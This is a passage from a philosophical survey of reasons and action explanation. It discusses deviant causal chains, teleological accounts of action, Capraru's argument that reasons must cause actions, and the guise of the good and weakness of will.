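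The example refutes any rule that excludes every movement an intention causes through nervousness, but whether it refutes Mele is less clear. A singer's brain may still send detailed instructions to her throat, with the tension only helping her to carry them out, whereas the climber's nervousness replaced such instructions. Sehon adds the case of a pianist playing a very fast run, who no longer intends each note as she plays it. Mele could say that a single intention releases the instructions for the whole run. Both replies require causalists to explain the difference between movements that an intention controls and movements that it merely sets off.

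### Guidance and sensitivity

John Searle required an intention to remain effective throughout the action. An intention that merely makes the climber nervous fails this condition because it does not guide her hands as they open. Keil objects that nobody can keep an intention effective once the bullet has left the gun. If Searle means only that the agent must stay in control, he is using a notion that the causal theory was supposed to explain.

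Harry Frankfurt suggested that an agent can guide something without actually causing anything. A driver coasting downhill may never touch the controls because she is content with the car's speed and direction, yet she is guiding the car because she is ready to intervene. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* takes up this idea and recommends that philosophers stop trying to defend the causal theory against deviant cases and start from the intuition that control is the mark of agency. Frankfurt's example does show that an intention need not be causing something at every moment. But a causalist can say that being ready to intervene is itself causal, since it means that the driver's intention would make her brake if the car went too fast.

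Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop require the movement to be sensitive to what the agent intends, so that if she had intended something slightly different, she would have moved in a correspondingly different way. The climber fails this test, because even if she had intended to let the rope out slowly, her nervous hands would have slipped just the same. The nervous singer would have sung a different note if she had intended to, so she passes. This makes sensitivity more promising than a ban on nervousness. Keil objects that Davidson cannot use this test, because it depends on the content of the intention, which plays no part in causation as Davidson understands it. Causalists who think that the properties of a cause matter can still use it.

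### Recent repairs

Yashin (2025), in *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, tests these proposals on devices that translate brain activity into commands for a computer. He imagines one that lets its user only select or delete an icon on a screen. Small changes in the user's intention do not affect the result, and the device reads brain activity too briefly for the user to guide the operation continuously. Yet a paralysed patient may have no other way of affecting the world. Yashin concludes that accounts based on sensitivity or continuous guidance cannot explain these actions. A defender of sensitivity could reply that the device responds to the one difference that matters, since the icon would have disappeared if the user had intended to delete it.

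Yashin then adds an accident. The user intends to select an icon but happens to blink, which disturbs the recording of his brain activity. The device would otherwise have missed his intention, but the disturbance causes it to detect the intention and select the icon. Yashin thinks the user was not in control. Brand's requirement does not exclude this case. The intention did not cause the blink, so the blink is not a step between the intention and the result.

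Two of the newer causalist accounts, by Berent Enç and J. Roloff, appeal to how intentions have worked in evolution or in the agent's own history. Yashin doubts that these accounts can cover a designed device. He prefers accounts such as those of Jesús Aguilar and Joshua Shepherd, which require the route from intention to result to be reliable. On Shepherd's account, the same kind of route must regularly lead to what the agent intends across a range of similar circumstances, which rules out a lucky blink.

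Reliability alone may not distinguish deviant cases from normal ones. If the device makes an error in processing the signal and a second error happens to cancel the first, Yashin counts the case as deviant. Now suppose a nearly perfect device has an extra module that sometimes switches commands at random. The module is about to turn "select" into "delete", but it malfunctions, and the device selects the icon. Yashin thinks the user acts normally in this case, even though the two devices succeed equally often and the user cannot tell them apart. The difference is that the module is not part of the system through which the user acts. Yashin leaves open how to decide what belongs to that system. We may want to exclude the module because it interferes with what the device is *for*, but a causalist who wants to explain purposes by causes must then explain the device's purpose in causal terms.

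McDonnell, in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, looks for the answer in causation itself. Stephen Yablo has proposed that causes must be proportional to their effects, which means roughly that a cause should include what the effect depended on and nothing more. McDonnell argues that three well-known deviant chains violate this constraint. In the climber's case, the argument might be that any equally upsetting thought would have made her lose her grip, so the content of her desire was superfluous. This would explain why the desire does not count as the cause of the slip in the relevant sense. But the test should not exclude an action just because the person would have done the same thing for another reason.

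### Whether "right" has a causal meaning

Keil and G. F. Schueler think these repairs fail for a more general reason. The phrase "in the right way" is normative because it sets a standard that events can meet or fail to meet. Natural causation has no such standard, and the climber's slip follows the laws of nature just as a deliberate release would. Keil compares deviance to the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effect only in that nobody wants them. Being unwanted is not a physical property, and he thinks deviance, too, exists only in relation to what the agent intended.

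The argument shows that causalists must explain what makes a causal chain the right one, but some causal description might still fit exactly the cases we call right. Doctors may classify a drug's effects by what patients want, but they can still describe how the drug produces each effect. Keil also points out that the ways a chain can go wrong, described physically, may have nothing in common except that we call them deviant. A list of them would not explain what makes something an action. Sensitivity and reliability are attempts at a more general explanation, and it is still open whether they succeed.

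Davidson did not expect causalists to be able to state exactly how attitudes must cause an action, because he thought such a statement would be one of the strict mental laws whose existence he denied. Other causalists can reject that denial, which removes part of his reason for pessimism. *On deviant causal chains* argues that no general criterion is needed. Barry, like Roth, thinks that a causalist can give up the hope of explaining "in order to" entirely in terms of causes and still hold that reasons cause actions.

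### The climber on the teleological theory

Sehon does not have to say how an intention must cause an action, but he does have to explain why the climber was not aiming to get rid of the man when she loosened her grip. On their own, his rules for finding an agent's goal support the conclusion that she was, because loosening her grip was a very good means of getting rid of the weight and she valued being out of danger.

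Löhrer would check the explanation against what else we know about the agent, as in the case of Sally, who deleted her paper by mistake. If the climber cares about her partner and snatches at the rope as it slips, it makes little sense to say that she was trying to drop him. Sehon can also ask what she would have done if cutting the rope had been the only way to free herself. She would not have reached for a knife, and her hands would probably have gone slack anyway, so her behaviour did not depend on what would serve the goal.

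This works well for a climber who never decided to let go. Suppose instead that she has decided to, and her hands start to shake and slip a second before she would have opened them. She is not horrified, and she would have used a knife if necessary. Almost everything about her now fits the explanation that she let go on purpose. Sehon could point out that her hands would have slipped even if she had changed her mind at the last moment, but Peacocke and Bishop use the same kind of fact. Sehon would treat it as evidence about what she directed her behaviour at, while they would say it shows whether her intention caused her movement in the right way. We can't tell from this case which of them is right.

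Barry argues that every case of causal deviance is also a case of teleological deviance, in which the agent's goal explains what happens but not in the right way. His argument assumes that a goal that causes behaviour also explains it teleologically, which Sehon denies. Barry's better example is Andy, a terrible basketball player who throws the ball wildly, intending to score with that very throw. An onlooker laughs so hard that he falls against a switch and turns on a fan, which blows the ball into the basket. Andy threw the ball in order to score, and he scored, but he did not score intentionally. The teleologist can explain the throw but needs something more to explain why Andy did not score intentionally, just as the causalist needs something more in the case of the wild pigs.

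There are also broader arguments that deviance is a problem for non-causal theories as well as causal ones. *Reasons and Action Explanation* argues that any theory of action has to explain how an agent's reasons guide her. In *Deviant Formal Causation*, Paul finds a kind of deviance in the view that practical knowledge gives an action its form, and presents this as a new argument for the causal theory.

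### Norm and the Martians

Mele uses an example to argue that the teleologist needs causes too. Norm is about to climb a ladder to get his hat from the roof. Martians read his mind, paralyse his body and move his muscles with electrical jolts, so that his body moves exactly as he intended. If they see any sign that he is about to change his mind, they give him back control. Norm's movements fit his plans and serve a goal he values, so the teleological theory seems to imply that he is climbing the ladder in order to get his hat. But Mele thinks Norm isn't doing anything, because the Martians are moving him. If Mele is right, an agent directs her behaviour at a goal only if that behaviour has the right causes.

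Sehon replies that Norm *is* acting, and his 2016 book gives two main reasons, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. First, if Norm had been about to shoot someone and the Martians had moved his finger in this way, we would hold him fully responsible. The reviewer answers that we would do so only if we already believed he had acted. Second, Sehon imagines Jane, who has a paralysed finger. Doctors implant a device in her brain that detects when she is about to move it, and a computer then makes the finger move just as she planned. Sehon thinks we would treat these movements like any of her other actions. But the reviewer thinks that if a computer moved someone's whole body in this way, the movements would not seem to be that person's actions.

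Sehon seems to be right about Jane. Yashin describes a paralysed woman with 96 electrodes in her motor cortex who reported moving a robotic arm "automatically", without giving it separate mental commands. It would be strange to say that she never moved it. But a device can't decide not to help, as the Martians could, so someone can accept Sehon's view of Jane and still have doubts about Norm.

The reviewer then changes the example so that the Martians take over before Norm has any thought of climbing. Sehon agrees that Norm does not act in this case, and says that his theory implies this, because Norm would be amazed to find his body climbing a ladder and the supposed goal would not make sense of that. The reviewer objects that people can surprise themselves while acting. Someone deep in thought may be amazed to find himself in the kitchen, drawn there by the smell of fresh cookies. This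 is a weak parallel, because he can turn round and leave as soon as he notices, whereas Norm cannot stop.

In a third version, Norm wants to climb the ladder but has not yet decided to when the Martians start moving him. The reviewer expects Sehon to say that Norm acts here, and asks how merely adding a desire could turn something that happens to him into an action. But Sehon could instead treat this case like the second one, because Norm has not decided to climb and so would still be surprised.

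This leaves the original Norm, who is not surprised at all. Barry finds it puzzling that Sehon counts him as acting, because the Martians' wish to help, not Norm's own goal, moves his body. This overlooks that the Martians read his mind and do what he intends, so his intention is among the causes of his climbing. His movements are also sensitive to what he intends, so an account that required only sensitivity would count him as acting too. If we think he is not acting, the example shows that behaviour can fit an agent's goals without being an action. But it does not support the causal theory in particular, since a causalist would also have to explain why a route through the Martians is the wrong one.

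### Löhrer's assessment in 2006

Löhrer concluded in a 2006 article that the dispute between causalists and teleologists had reached a stalemate. Causalists lacked a causal account of what deviance is. Teleologists criticised them effectively but had trouble using counterfactual situations to show which goal an action served.

He thought that teleologists faced a counterpart to deviant causal chains. Since there are many ways to reach a goal and many goals an action could serve, it may be hard to tell whether someone who acts in an unusual way is taking a detour to the goal we had in mind or pursuing another one. Sehon starts from what the agent did and looks for the best goal it could serve, whereas an agent normally starts from a goal and looks for the means. Löhrer compares Sehon's procedure to Pascal's satire of the Jesuits, in which a man may fight a duel as long as he names honour rather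 than revenge as his purpose. The comparison is a little unfair, because Sehon is trying to find out the duellist's purpose, not to excuse him. But it shows how easily an interpreter could find a respectable goal for almost any action.

Löhrer considered tying goals more closely to means. On this proposal, to have a goal is to have a rule for finding the means of reaching it. Each goal would have a standard means, and other means would count as pursuing the same goal only if we could show that they were variants of the standard one. Someone who thinks bombing is the best way to bring peace to a country would then have to ask whether the peace she has in mind is the same goal that negotiation would achieve. Löhrer saw that the proposal suits activities with standard procedures, such as making things, better than going to a café to meet friends, and he regarded it as too idealised.

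He was also unpersuaded by Mele's demand that a teleologist say what caused the agent to direct her behaviour at a goal. He suspected that it only repeated the causalist's idea of what an explanation must provide. By 2016 he was defending the teleological theory, and argued that every attempt to explain "in the right way" in purely causal terms had failed. He now identified an agent's goal by using much the same counterfactuals that he had found so hard to weigh ten years earlier.

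## Why people's actions usually fit their reasons

If a woman wants to meet her friends and knows that they are at the café, she will probably go there. She might fall ill, forget, or decide to stay at home, but someone who regularly predicts that she will go will be right far more often than wrong. Capraru accepts that Ginet, Wilson and Sehon have plausible answers to Davidson's challenge, which is to say what makes a reason the one an agent acted on. But he argues that they have not explained why people so often do what they have reason to do. If reasons do not cause actions, this regularity looks like an enormous coincidence.

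It is easy to overlook that people's actions usually fit their reasons. Many children ask how cars move, but few ask how animals do, because they expect animals to move by themselves. Similarly, we wonder why someone keeps putting off a letter she needs to write, but not why someone else writes hers. Capraru thinks both the delay and the writing need explaining.

Capraru models his argument on Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of science would be a miracle if scientific theories were not at least roughly true. Jerry Fodor had used the same reasoning to argue that beliefs and desires exist, since we can predict what people will do by attributing these states to them. Sehon and Ginet agree that people have beliefs, desires and reasons, so Capraru asks them why reasons predict actions if reasons don't cause them. This puzzle differs from the question of how the mind moves the body, because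 people also imagine or concentrate on things when they have reason to, often without moving.

D'Oro might refuse to answer, since she thinks that we give reasons to make sense of actions, not to explain how they came about. Capraru grants that nobody has to explain everything, and that a geologist need not say why carnivores tend to have claws. But if the geologist's claims about rocks implied that this was a coincidence, that would count against them. He thinks the same objection applies to D'Oro, because her denial that reasons are causes implies that actions fit reasons by coincidence. She could reply that the two fit because we construct people's reasons after they have acted. But the woman's friends expect her at three o'clock before she has left home, and they are usually right.

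### What causalists can say about the regularity

How well causalists can explain why people's actions usually fit their reasons depends on what causation is. On some theories, causes produce their effects. Storm clouds regularly come before thunderstorms because the clouds produce the storms. In the same way, if wanting to meet one's friends tends to produce visits to wherever they are, we should expect such visits to regularly follow the desire.

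On other theories, causation is a pattern in what happens or would happen. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, sets out a simple version based on David Hume's work. One event causes a second if the two are next to each other in space and time, the first comes before the second, and events like the second regularly follow events like the first. Since actions regularly follow reasons, Capraru thinks causalism is then almost trivially true. People don't act on all their reasons, but few causes outside fundamental physics always have their effects. The drug benfluorex, for example, causes fatal heart failure in only some cases.

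Capraru expects more sophisticated theories of causation to give the same result. Some philosophers say that a cause makes its effect more probable, and having a reason does make an action more probable. Others say that the effect would not have happened without the cause, and the woman would normally have stayed at home if she had not wanted to see her friends. Interventionists hold, roughly, that one thing causes another if we could change the second by changing only the first. If we could remove the woman's wish to see her friends but leave her taste for coffee as it was, she would not go, because the coffee was not what moved her. Capraru's example of the avocados and the yogurt shows that an action may still happen when the reason for it disappears, because a second reason may take over. But backup causes are a problem for counterfactual theories of causation in general, so they are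 no special reason to doubt that reasons are causes.

The argument is weaker than he suggests if we assume the simple regularity theory of causation. That theory counts too many things as causes. Thomas Reid pointed out that day regularly follows night, though night does not cause day. Kistler adds that some laws connect things that are not cause and effect. For example, we can calculate a pendulum's length from its period, but the period does not cause the length. An opponent could likewise say that reasons are regularly connected with actions without causing them.

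Another difficulty is that, on the regularity theory, the most basic regularities have no explanation. Capraru replies that they can still explain particular events. We can explain why this woman went to the café by citing her wish and the general truth that people tend to act on such wishes, even if nothing explains that truth. The reply is consistent, but his challenge was to explain the general truth itself. A regularity theorist could do that only by deriving it from deeper regularities, perhaps in psychology. The argument therefore works best for those who think that causes produce their effects, a view Capraru says he leans towards.

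### A fundamental fact about agents

Wilson considered the closely related question of why people would not have acted as they did without the reasons they had. In 1989 he answered that people will not even try to perform an action unless they have an objective it might promote, and he took this to be a fundamental fact about agency.

Capraru wonders about the pointless behaviour in Camus and Kafka, but his main objection is that Wilson explains only half of the regularity, namely that people don't do things they have no reason to do. The other half is that they usually *would* do them if they had a strong enough reason and no better reason against it. The woman had no reason to visit the museum today, but she would probably have gone if her friends had been there. This second half does not follow from what "agency" means, since people who procrastinate are agents too.

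The fit between people's actions and their reasons also seems to have an explanation. Capraru imagines that after a bad night he eats a whole meringue pie that he had meant to share with his dinner guests. The next day he is rational and eats sensibly because he has slept well. If people's rationality varies with how tired they are, it is hard to regard it as a basic fact. The example does not show that reasons are causes, though. Wilson could say that sleep restores our ability to direct our behaviour at goals. He would then have to say more about what this ability is, and causalists already have a proposal.

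### Many causal stories with nothing physical in common

Sehon agrees that every rational action has a causal story behind it, but he denies that these stories have any physical property in common. One person meets her friends by walking to a café, another by calling a taxi, and a third by cancelling a dentist's appointment, and different things happen in their brains and muscles. If all such cases share nothing that physical science can identify, then physical science cannot explain in general why people act rationally.

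Capraru accepts that physics will probably never define rational behaviour. But other sciences study causes too, and cognitive science might describe a causal pattern that many different physical processes share. He compares this to natural selection. Fur keeps one animal warm and blubber another, and physics has no general description of the process that gave both animals what they needed. Biologists conclude from this that natural selection can take many physical forms, not that the fit between organisms and their surroundings is a basic fact that has nothing to do with causes.

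The comparison answers Sehon's argument as it stands, but biologists can also say what all cases of natural selection have in common. Organisms vary, they pass on some of their differences, and some leave more offspring because of them. Causalists have only a sketch of the corresponding pattern for actions, in which a state that represents a goal and a state that represents the circumstances together control what the agent does. To turn the sketch into a definition of acting for a reason, they would have to exclude deviant causal chains, and they still disagree about how. But they don't need a definition to explain why actions *usually* fit reasons, because deviant cases like the nervous climber's are rare.

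Sehon could reply that he means "physical science" to include cognitive science. Capraru answers that Sehon would then need to argue that the causal stories have nothing in common, because this is far from obvious.

### Parallel causes, and intentions as a halfway house

Leibniz thought that mind and body correspond without affecting each other because God arranged both from the start. An opponent of the causal theory could similarly say that reasons and actions belong to separate causal chains with a common origin in the distant past. Capraru rejects this as needlessly complicated.

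A common cause closer to the action is more plausible. A drop in air pressure causes both the barometer's fall and the storm that follows, but the barometer does not cause the storm. Similarly, some unknown brain state may produce first the reason and then the action. Capraru concedes that discovering such a state would answer his challenge, but nobody has done so.

Such a discovery might not refute causalism either. The legal philosopher Michael Moore has suggested a version of causalism that does not require causation, hoping to reconcile human agency with Benjamin Libet's experiments, which raised doubts about whether our intentions produce our movements. Sartorio (2024), in *Causalism Without Causation*, agrees that causalism can survive in this form, but for different reasons. If they are right, much of the causal theory could survive even if reasons turned out to predict actions without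 causing them, as a barometer predicts the weather.

Ginet could also say that intentions cause actions and that people form their intentions in the light of their reasons. This would explain why actions fit reasons, but only if we know why intentions fit reasons. "In the light of" is a metaphor, and Capraru asks what it stands for. If it means that reasons cause intentions, then reasons cause actions after all, because intentions cause actions. Otherwise, the fit between reasons and intentions is the same coincidence one step earlier. Sehon could say that we also form intentions for the sake of goals, but this would only be another case of the regularity we wanted to explain.

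### What the trip to the cinema implies

Both sides agree that the woman would have gone to the cinema if her friends had been meeting there. Löhrer counts this in favour of the teleological theory, because people usually think it is causal explanations that let us work out what would have happened in other circumstances. Stoutland thinks it shows that the supposedly teleological explanation is causal.

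Sehon argued that the two kinds of explanation have different consequences. If the woman went in order to meet her friends, she would have stayed at home without that *goal*. If her desire to meet them caused her to go, she would have stayed at home without that *desire*. Stoutland replies that these consequences differ only because having a goal is not the same as having a desire. Either way, she would not have gone if something had been missing, and he takes this to be a claim about what produced the walk.

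An interventionist can make the point with an experiment. At half past two, one of the friends sends the woman a message saying that they have moved to the cinema, and she changes direction. The message changed where she believed her friends were, and this changed where she went. On the interventionist view, that is good evidence that her belief was among the causes of her route. Von Wright held an early view of this kind, although he was one of the best-known opponents of the causal theory of action. He connected causes with our ability to bring things about by intervening in nature. But he thought we intervene to verify a *necessary* connection, and no message makes it necessary that the woman will go to the cinema. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* entry presents modern interventionism as an improvement on older manipulation theories of causation,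 and modern interventionists generally don't require causes to make their effects necessary.

A teleologist can point out that one thing may depend on another without being its effect. In Kistler's example, the high-density cholesterol in someone's blood does not cause her to have cholesterol in her blood, because it *is* some of that cholesterol. Similarly, the woman's walking in order to meet her friends already includes her walking, so it can't have caused her to walk. McLaughlin's argument about trying has the same form. But this point doesn't apply to the message, because believing that her friends are at the cinema does not imply going anywhere, and we can change that belief without directly interfering with her legs.

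The better reply is to accept that her belief and desire were causes in the interventionist's sense, but deny that we are talking about causes when we say she went in order to meet her friends. Wilson's position allows this reply, but to make it Sehon would have to give up his claim that reasons do not cause actions.

### If reasons are causes, does causing make them the reasons?

Capraru has a second argument against teleologists who make this concession but deny that causing the walk is what made the woman's wish her reason. He calls their view accidental causalism and argues as follows:

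1. Some relation holds between an action and the reason for which the agent did it, and makes it that reason.
2. The reason for which an agent did something also caused her to do it.
3. So wherever this relation holds, causation holds too.

If the relation is not causation, he says, we need to know why the two occur together. Until someone explains this, we should conclude that it is causation, as essential causalism holds.

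This argument is weaker than the first. The steps show that every reason someone acts on is a cause, but the climber's case shows that not every desire that causes the right result is a reason she acts on. Also, two things can go together because one is part of the other. Every murderer has caused a death because causing a death is part of murder, though not the whole of it. Acting for a reason could similarly involve being caused to act by that reason and also directing the action at a goal. A teleologist who says this has explained why the two go together, but also admits that acting for a purpose is partly a causal matter.

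### Two independent bodies of truth

Sehon rejects causal accounts of reasons partly because he thinks everyday psychology and physical science are logically independent, meaning that they don't contradict each other and neither follows from the other. His argument, as Worley explains it, concerns their vocabularies. Everyday psychology describes people's goals, which physical science doesn't mention. To derive a statement about someone's goals from physical science, or to show that physical science contradicts it, we would need general principles that connect the two vocabularies. These principles would have to define goals in causal terms, which Sehon thinks nobody can do.

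He does not conclude that everyday psychology is just a useful fiction. Engineers use Newton's mechanics without believing it is exactly true, but we know why it works as well as it does. If there were no beliefs or goals, we would have no similar explanation of why assuming them works so well.

But if independence is true, physical science can't explain why everyday psychology succeeds. Sehon accepts as a brute fact that people have goals worth having and act in suitable ways to reach them. He admits that, other things being equal, a theory that derived this fact from physical science would be better than his own. This is a problem for him because he also holds that it is unreasonable to prefer a theory that leaves significantly more mysteries unexplained. His position therefore depends on causal analyses failing permanently, not just so far.

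Stoutland objects that there is no mystery. In an example from Steven Pinker, two people agree to meet at a bar in Chicago in two months, and both turn up. Pinker is amazed that ordinary people can predict the paths of two distant objects to within inches and minutes. Stoutland replies that nobody predicted any paths. We could predict only that the two would keep their agreement, not how they would travel or how their limbs would move. People keep agreements because they grew up among others who make and keep them, and evolution favoured creatures who could learn to live in this way. Stoutland also says that being able to give and understand reasons is part of what it is to be a human agent, though he grants that this tells us very little about why reason explanations succeed.

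Evolution and upbringing surely explain a good deal. But keeping an agreement is itself a case of doing what one has reason to do, so we can still ask why having agreed to come makes people come. Stoutland has an answer that Sehon lacks, because he thinks reasons are causes in Anscombe's broad sense, on which an effect is what comes from its cause. If Klaus gives money to a beggar because he thinks she is poor, that belief is enough to make him give it this time, although he might walk past her tomorrow in the same circumstances. So Stoutland explains why actions usually fit reasons partly by rejecting Sehon's claim that reason explanations are not causal.

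Worley shows how a teleologist might avoid the mystery without giving up as much. We might say that a chess program tries to control the centre early in the game. We attribute this goal to it by asking what makes best sense of its moves, and Sehon may be right that no science can replace such attributions. But we also know why they work, because someone designed the program to play well and we can study how it does so. There could also be an explanation of how human brains come to produce behaviour that makes sense. The goals we attribute might then be irreducible even though our success in attributing them has an explanation. This seems to be the best position open to Sehon. A causalist will expect such an explanation to mention states that amount to believing and wanting, and to show that they produce behaviour. If it does, reasons are causes, even if that is not what we mean when we cite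 them.

This also affects the objection from parsimony, which is that teleology adds both a second kind of explanation and an unexplained regularity. Löhrer's reply, that the causal reductions fail, addresses only the first part. Stoutland, who is not a teleologist, also needs two kinds of explanation. In his example, physics can explain why an object fell from a high window, but not why someone jumped. The unexplained regularity is the more serious problem, and Löhrer's reply does not address it.

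### Causes that we take for granted

Lilian O'Brien takes a position between the two sides in *Action explanation and its presuppositions* (2018), which examines what people take for granted when they ask for and give reasons. She argues that people presuppose that the agent's states of mind caused the action, but that these states explain the action by making it rational. She concludes that reason explanations are not causal explanations, because in a causal explanation the states would have to explain the action by causing it.

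Suppose someone asks why the woman went to the café. On O'Brien's view, the person asking already assumes that something the woman thought or wanted led her to go, and wants to know what made going there sensible for her. The answer "to meet her friends" explains this. O'Brien does not need to deny that reasons are causes, so she can answer Capraru's first argument in the same way as a causalist. But she disagrees with Davidson's claim that we give a causal explanation when we give a reason.

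But whether we presuppose something or mention it often depends on what the listener knows. Someone who explains a fire by a dropped match takes the oxygen for granted, but in a laboratory that is supposed to contain no oxygen, the oxygen would be the explanation. A listener who already knows that the woman likes coffee and wants to see her friends can see that either reason would make her walk sensible. If he still asks why she went, and hears that it was to meet her friends, he learns more than that going was rational. O'Brien could say that the listener learns which reason meets the presupposition. But that is what he wanted to know, and it seems to be a fact about what caused her to go.

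## Actions the agent sees as bad or pointless

The woman who walks to the café sees something good in meeting her friends, so we can easily explain her walk by the value she was aiming at. But people also do things that they seem to see little or no value in. A smoker lights a cigarette although she thinks it would be better not to. Someone ruins a rival's party, or his own career, apparently because it is bad. A man kicks his car when it won't start, though he doesn't expect this to help. If any of these people act intentionally while seeing nothing good in what they do, then explaining an action by the agent's reason can't always mean naming a value the agent aimed at.

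### The guise of the good

In *Intention*, Anscombe considers someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. If we ask what for, and he says for nothing and can't mention anything desirable about having it, Anscombe thinks we no longer understand him as wanting it. She holds that a person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good" (quoted in *On Desiring the Desirable*, 2009). He may be wrong that the mud has the good feature he mentions, but the feature must really be a form of good.

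The guise of the good is the general thesis that whoever acts intentionally sees something good in what she does. According to the survey *The Guise of the Good*, "good" covers the pleasant, the useful, the morally right and even the lesser evil. The action only has to look good to the agent in some way, so she can be badly mistaken about its value. Supporters mean the thesis as an account of what acting or desiring is, not as a generalisation about most people.

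Davidson's man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint looks like a counterexample to the thesis, since he doesn't think drinking it is worth doing even when he gives in. Yet the survey credits Davidson, along with Anscombe, with reviving the thesis. Davidson held that from the agent's point of view there is always something to be said for the action, though he called this sense of justification "somewhat anaemic". This is consistent with the paint example if having the yen is enough for there to be something to be said for drinking the paint. But then "I just want it" would also be an adequate answer to Anscombe's question about the mud, and there would be little point in asking it.

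Raz (2008), in *On the Guise of the Good*, bases his argument for the thesis on what it is to act intentionally. Someone who acts intentionally knows what she is doing, but so does someone who notices that she is falling downstairs. Only in the first case do the person's beliefs about what she is doing lead her to do it and guide her until she has finished. Raz infers that she approves of the action as she sees it, and so must believe it has some value, since value is what we approve of. On his view this belief is part of her intention, much as believing oneself in danger is part of being afraid. She need not have it in mind at the time or be able to put it into words.

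It is doubtful that an agent guided by a reason must also see something good in acting on it. Kieran Setiya imagines a father who runs from a burning house without warning his family. The father says that he can't justify running, and that the danger was not a good reason to flee but was the reason for which he fled. Setiya concludes that an agent needs only to be able to explain her action, not to see anything in its favour. Raz replies that if Jill kills Jim, we might explain the killing by her jealousy, by a sudden rage, or by her wish to inherit his money. He argues that only the last explains why she decided to kill him and did not resist the impulse, and that Setiya's account cannot distinguish it from the other two. A supporter of the thesis can also say that the father saw some good in staying alive, while thinking it no excuse. That is probably true of most people who would do what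 he did, but it is harder to believe of a father who thinks his life worthless without his family and still runs.

David Velleman objects that although a belief is an attempt to get the facts right, a desire is not an attempt to get values right. It aims only at its own satisfaction, whether or not that would be good. Sergio Tenenbaum takes the opposite view in *Appearances of the Good*, where he identifies desiring something with its appearing good to the agent. He points out that it is paradoxical to say "I believe it is raining, but it is false that it is raining", and thinks it equally paradoxical to say that one wants to use eye drops but that there is nothing good about using them. The parallel is imperfect, because the man with the yen for paint could say something very like the second sentence and we would understand him.

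Michael Stocker pointed out that people who are depressed or apathetic may still see what would be good but no longer want it. This counts against Tenenbaum's view that a person desires anything that appears good to her. It is compatible with the guise of the good itself, the thesis that we see good in what we want, because that thesis doesn't imply that we want everything we see as good.

### Doing what one judges worse

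Davidson says an agent acts incontinently if she does one thing intentionally, believes she could do another, and judges that, all things considered, the other would be better. Philosophers also call this weakness of will, or *akrasia*. It need not involve any moral failing, and the agent's judgement need not be correct.

The guise of the good allows for weakness of will without difficulty, because the smoker can see some good in the cigarette and more good in doing without it. The difficulty comes from two stronger principles, both of which Davidson found self-evident:

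1. If someone wants to do *x* more than she wants to do *y*, and believes herself free to do either, then she will intentionally do *x* if she does either of them intentionally.
2. If someone judges that it would be better to do *x* than to do *y*, then she wants to do *x* more than she wants to do *y*.

Davidson's two principles together imply that the smoker, if she acts intentionally, will do whatever she judges better. Davidson nevertheless thought it obvious that incontinent actions occur, so he distinguished two judgements. The smoker judges that not smoking is better *in the light of all her reasons*, but she can still judge outright that smoking is better, just as a juror might admit that the evidence as a whole points to guilt without concluding that the defendant is guilty. The two principles apply to her outright judgement, while the definition of incontinence applies to her judgement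 about all her reasons. She violates Davidson's principle of continence because she doesn't do what she judges best in the light of all her reasons.

Löhrer contrasts the principle of continence with Leibniz's principle of the best. The first is a demand, and he points out that it makes sense to demand something only of people who could fail to do it, for example by choosing the next best action. Leibniz's principle describes what the will always does. If not smoking appears best to the smoker, she can't choose to smoke, so a follower of Leibniz has to say that smoking appeared best to her when she lit the cigarette. Perhaps she had briefly changed her mind, as people often do. But some smokers say, while lighting up, that they are making a mistake. Aristotle compared what such people know to the knowledge of a drunk who mutters the verses of Empedocles, but it is hard to believe that this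 is true of all of them.

Tenenbaum's view suggests a better defence of Leibniz. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two lines looks longer even to someone who knows that they are equal. Similarly, the cigarette might still look best to the smoker even though she judges that it isn't. Since Leibniz's principle is about what *appears* best, it would then still hold as worded. This would also bring Leibniz close to Davidson, whose smoker always acts on her outright judgement. Davidson has the advantage of saying explicitly which judgement she acts against.

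A value-based account of reasons doesn't need Leibniz's principle, however, since Sehon's rule ranks only the goals that one piece of behaviour could serve. The smoker could be lighting a cigarette to calm her nerves, to annoy her husband or to damage her lungs. Calming her nerves is the most valuable of these, so the rule correctly gives it as her goal, even if she thinks a walk would have been better. Sehon's second principle is even weaker, requiring only that agents have goals of *some* value, given their circumstances and outlook.

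There is also independent reason to drop the demand for the best. Raz believes that people seldom have a strongest reason for one option, and *Beyond Rationalism* argues that we can still explain what they do. A woman who says that she drove downtown to get a haircut has told us the point of driving there. Her explanation can be good even if she doesn't say why she drove instead of taking the train.

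### Wanting something because it is bad

The guise of the good can explain ordinary spite fairly easily. If Al mows his lawn to get back at his neighbour, he probably thinks she deserves it or looks forward to the satisfaction. Self-destruction can often be explained in the same way, since a man who wrecks his career may feel that he deserves to fail. The harder cases involve people who seem to want something *because* it is bad. Augustine wrote that as a boy he stole pears with no motive except the evil itself, and Milton's Satan makes evil his good.

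Anscombe replied that even Satan is after something good, the freedom of a will that refuses to submit. Velleman objected that this makes him "a rather sappy Satan", who loves the good after all. Anscombe may well be right about Milton's Satan, who talks a great deal about freedom. But we can imagine someone with no such motive, and it would be dogmatic to insist that he must have one.

Raz accepts that people can deliberately invert values, and compares this to the way writers break rules of grammar for effect. In earlier work he argued that such a person isn't acting for reasons at all, and is drawn to the allure of being contrary. Such cases pose a difficulty for a value-based theory of explanation. A Satan who wants to do harm makes careful plans, changes them when they fail, and would do something else if it caused more misery. By every test Sehon uses, this Satan acts *in order to*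 do harm. If he sees no value in harm, then his action has a teleological explanation that mentions no value.

Wilson could accept this result, because he doesn't require an agent's objective to be good. Sehon could say that harm is of value given Satan's attitudes, because Satan prizes it. But Sehon denies that a rock wants to obey the laws of physics, so he has to explain why prizing harm is enough to make it valuable for Satan when merely wanting to obey those laws would not be enough for the rock.

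One of Raz's examples suggests a definite meaning for "seeing as good". Brian beats up a stranger in the street and, when asked why, says that the man is a foreigner. Asked why that is a reason, he replies that it just is. Raz still thinks Brian sees value in the beating, because he treats the man's being a foreigner as a consideration to weigh against others, which he would not do with a mere impulse. This meaning applies to Satan, because he also weighs considerations, but not to a rock. It is much weaker than Anscombe's meaning, which Brian fails to meet because she required the agent to mention something that really is a form of good.

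### Anger, grief and joy

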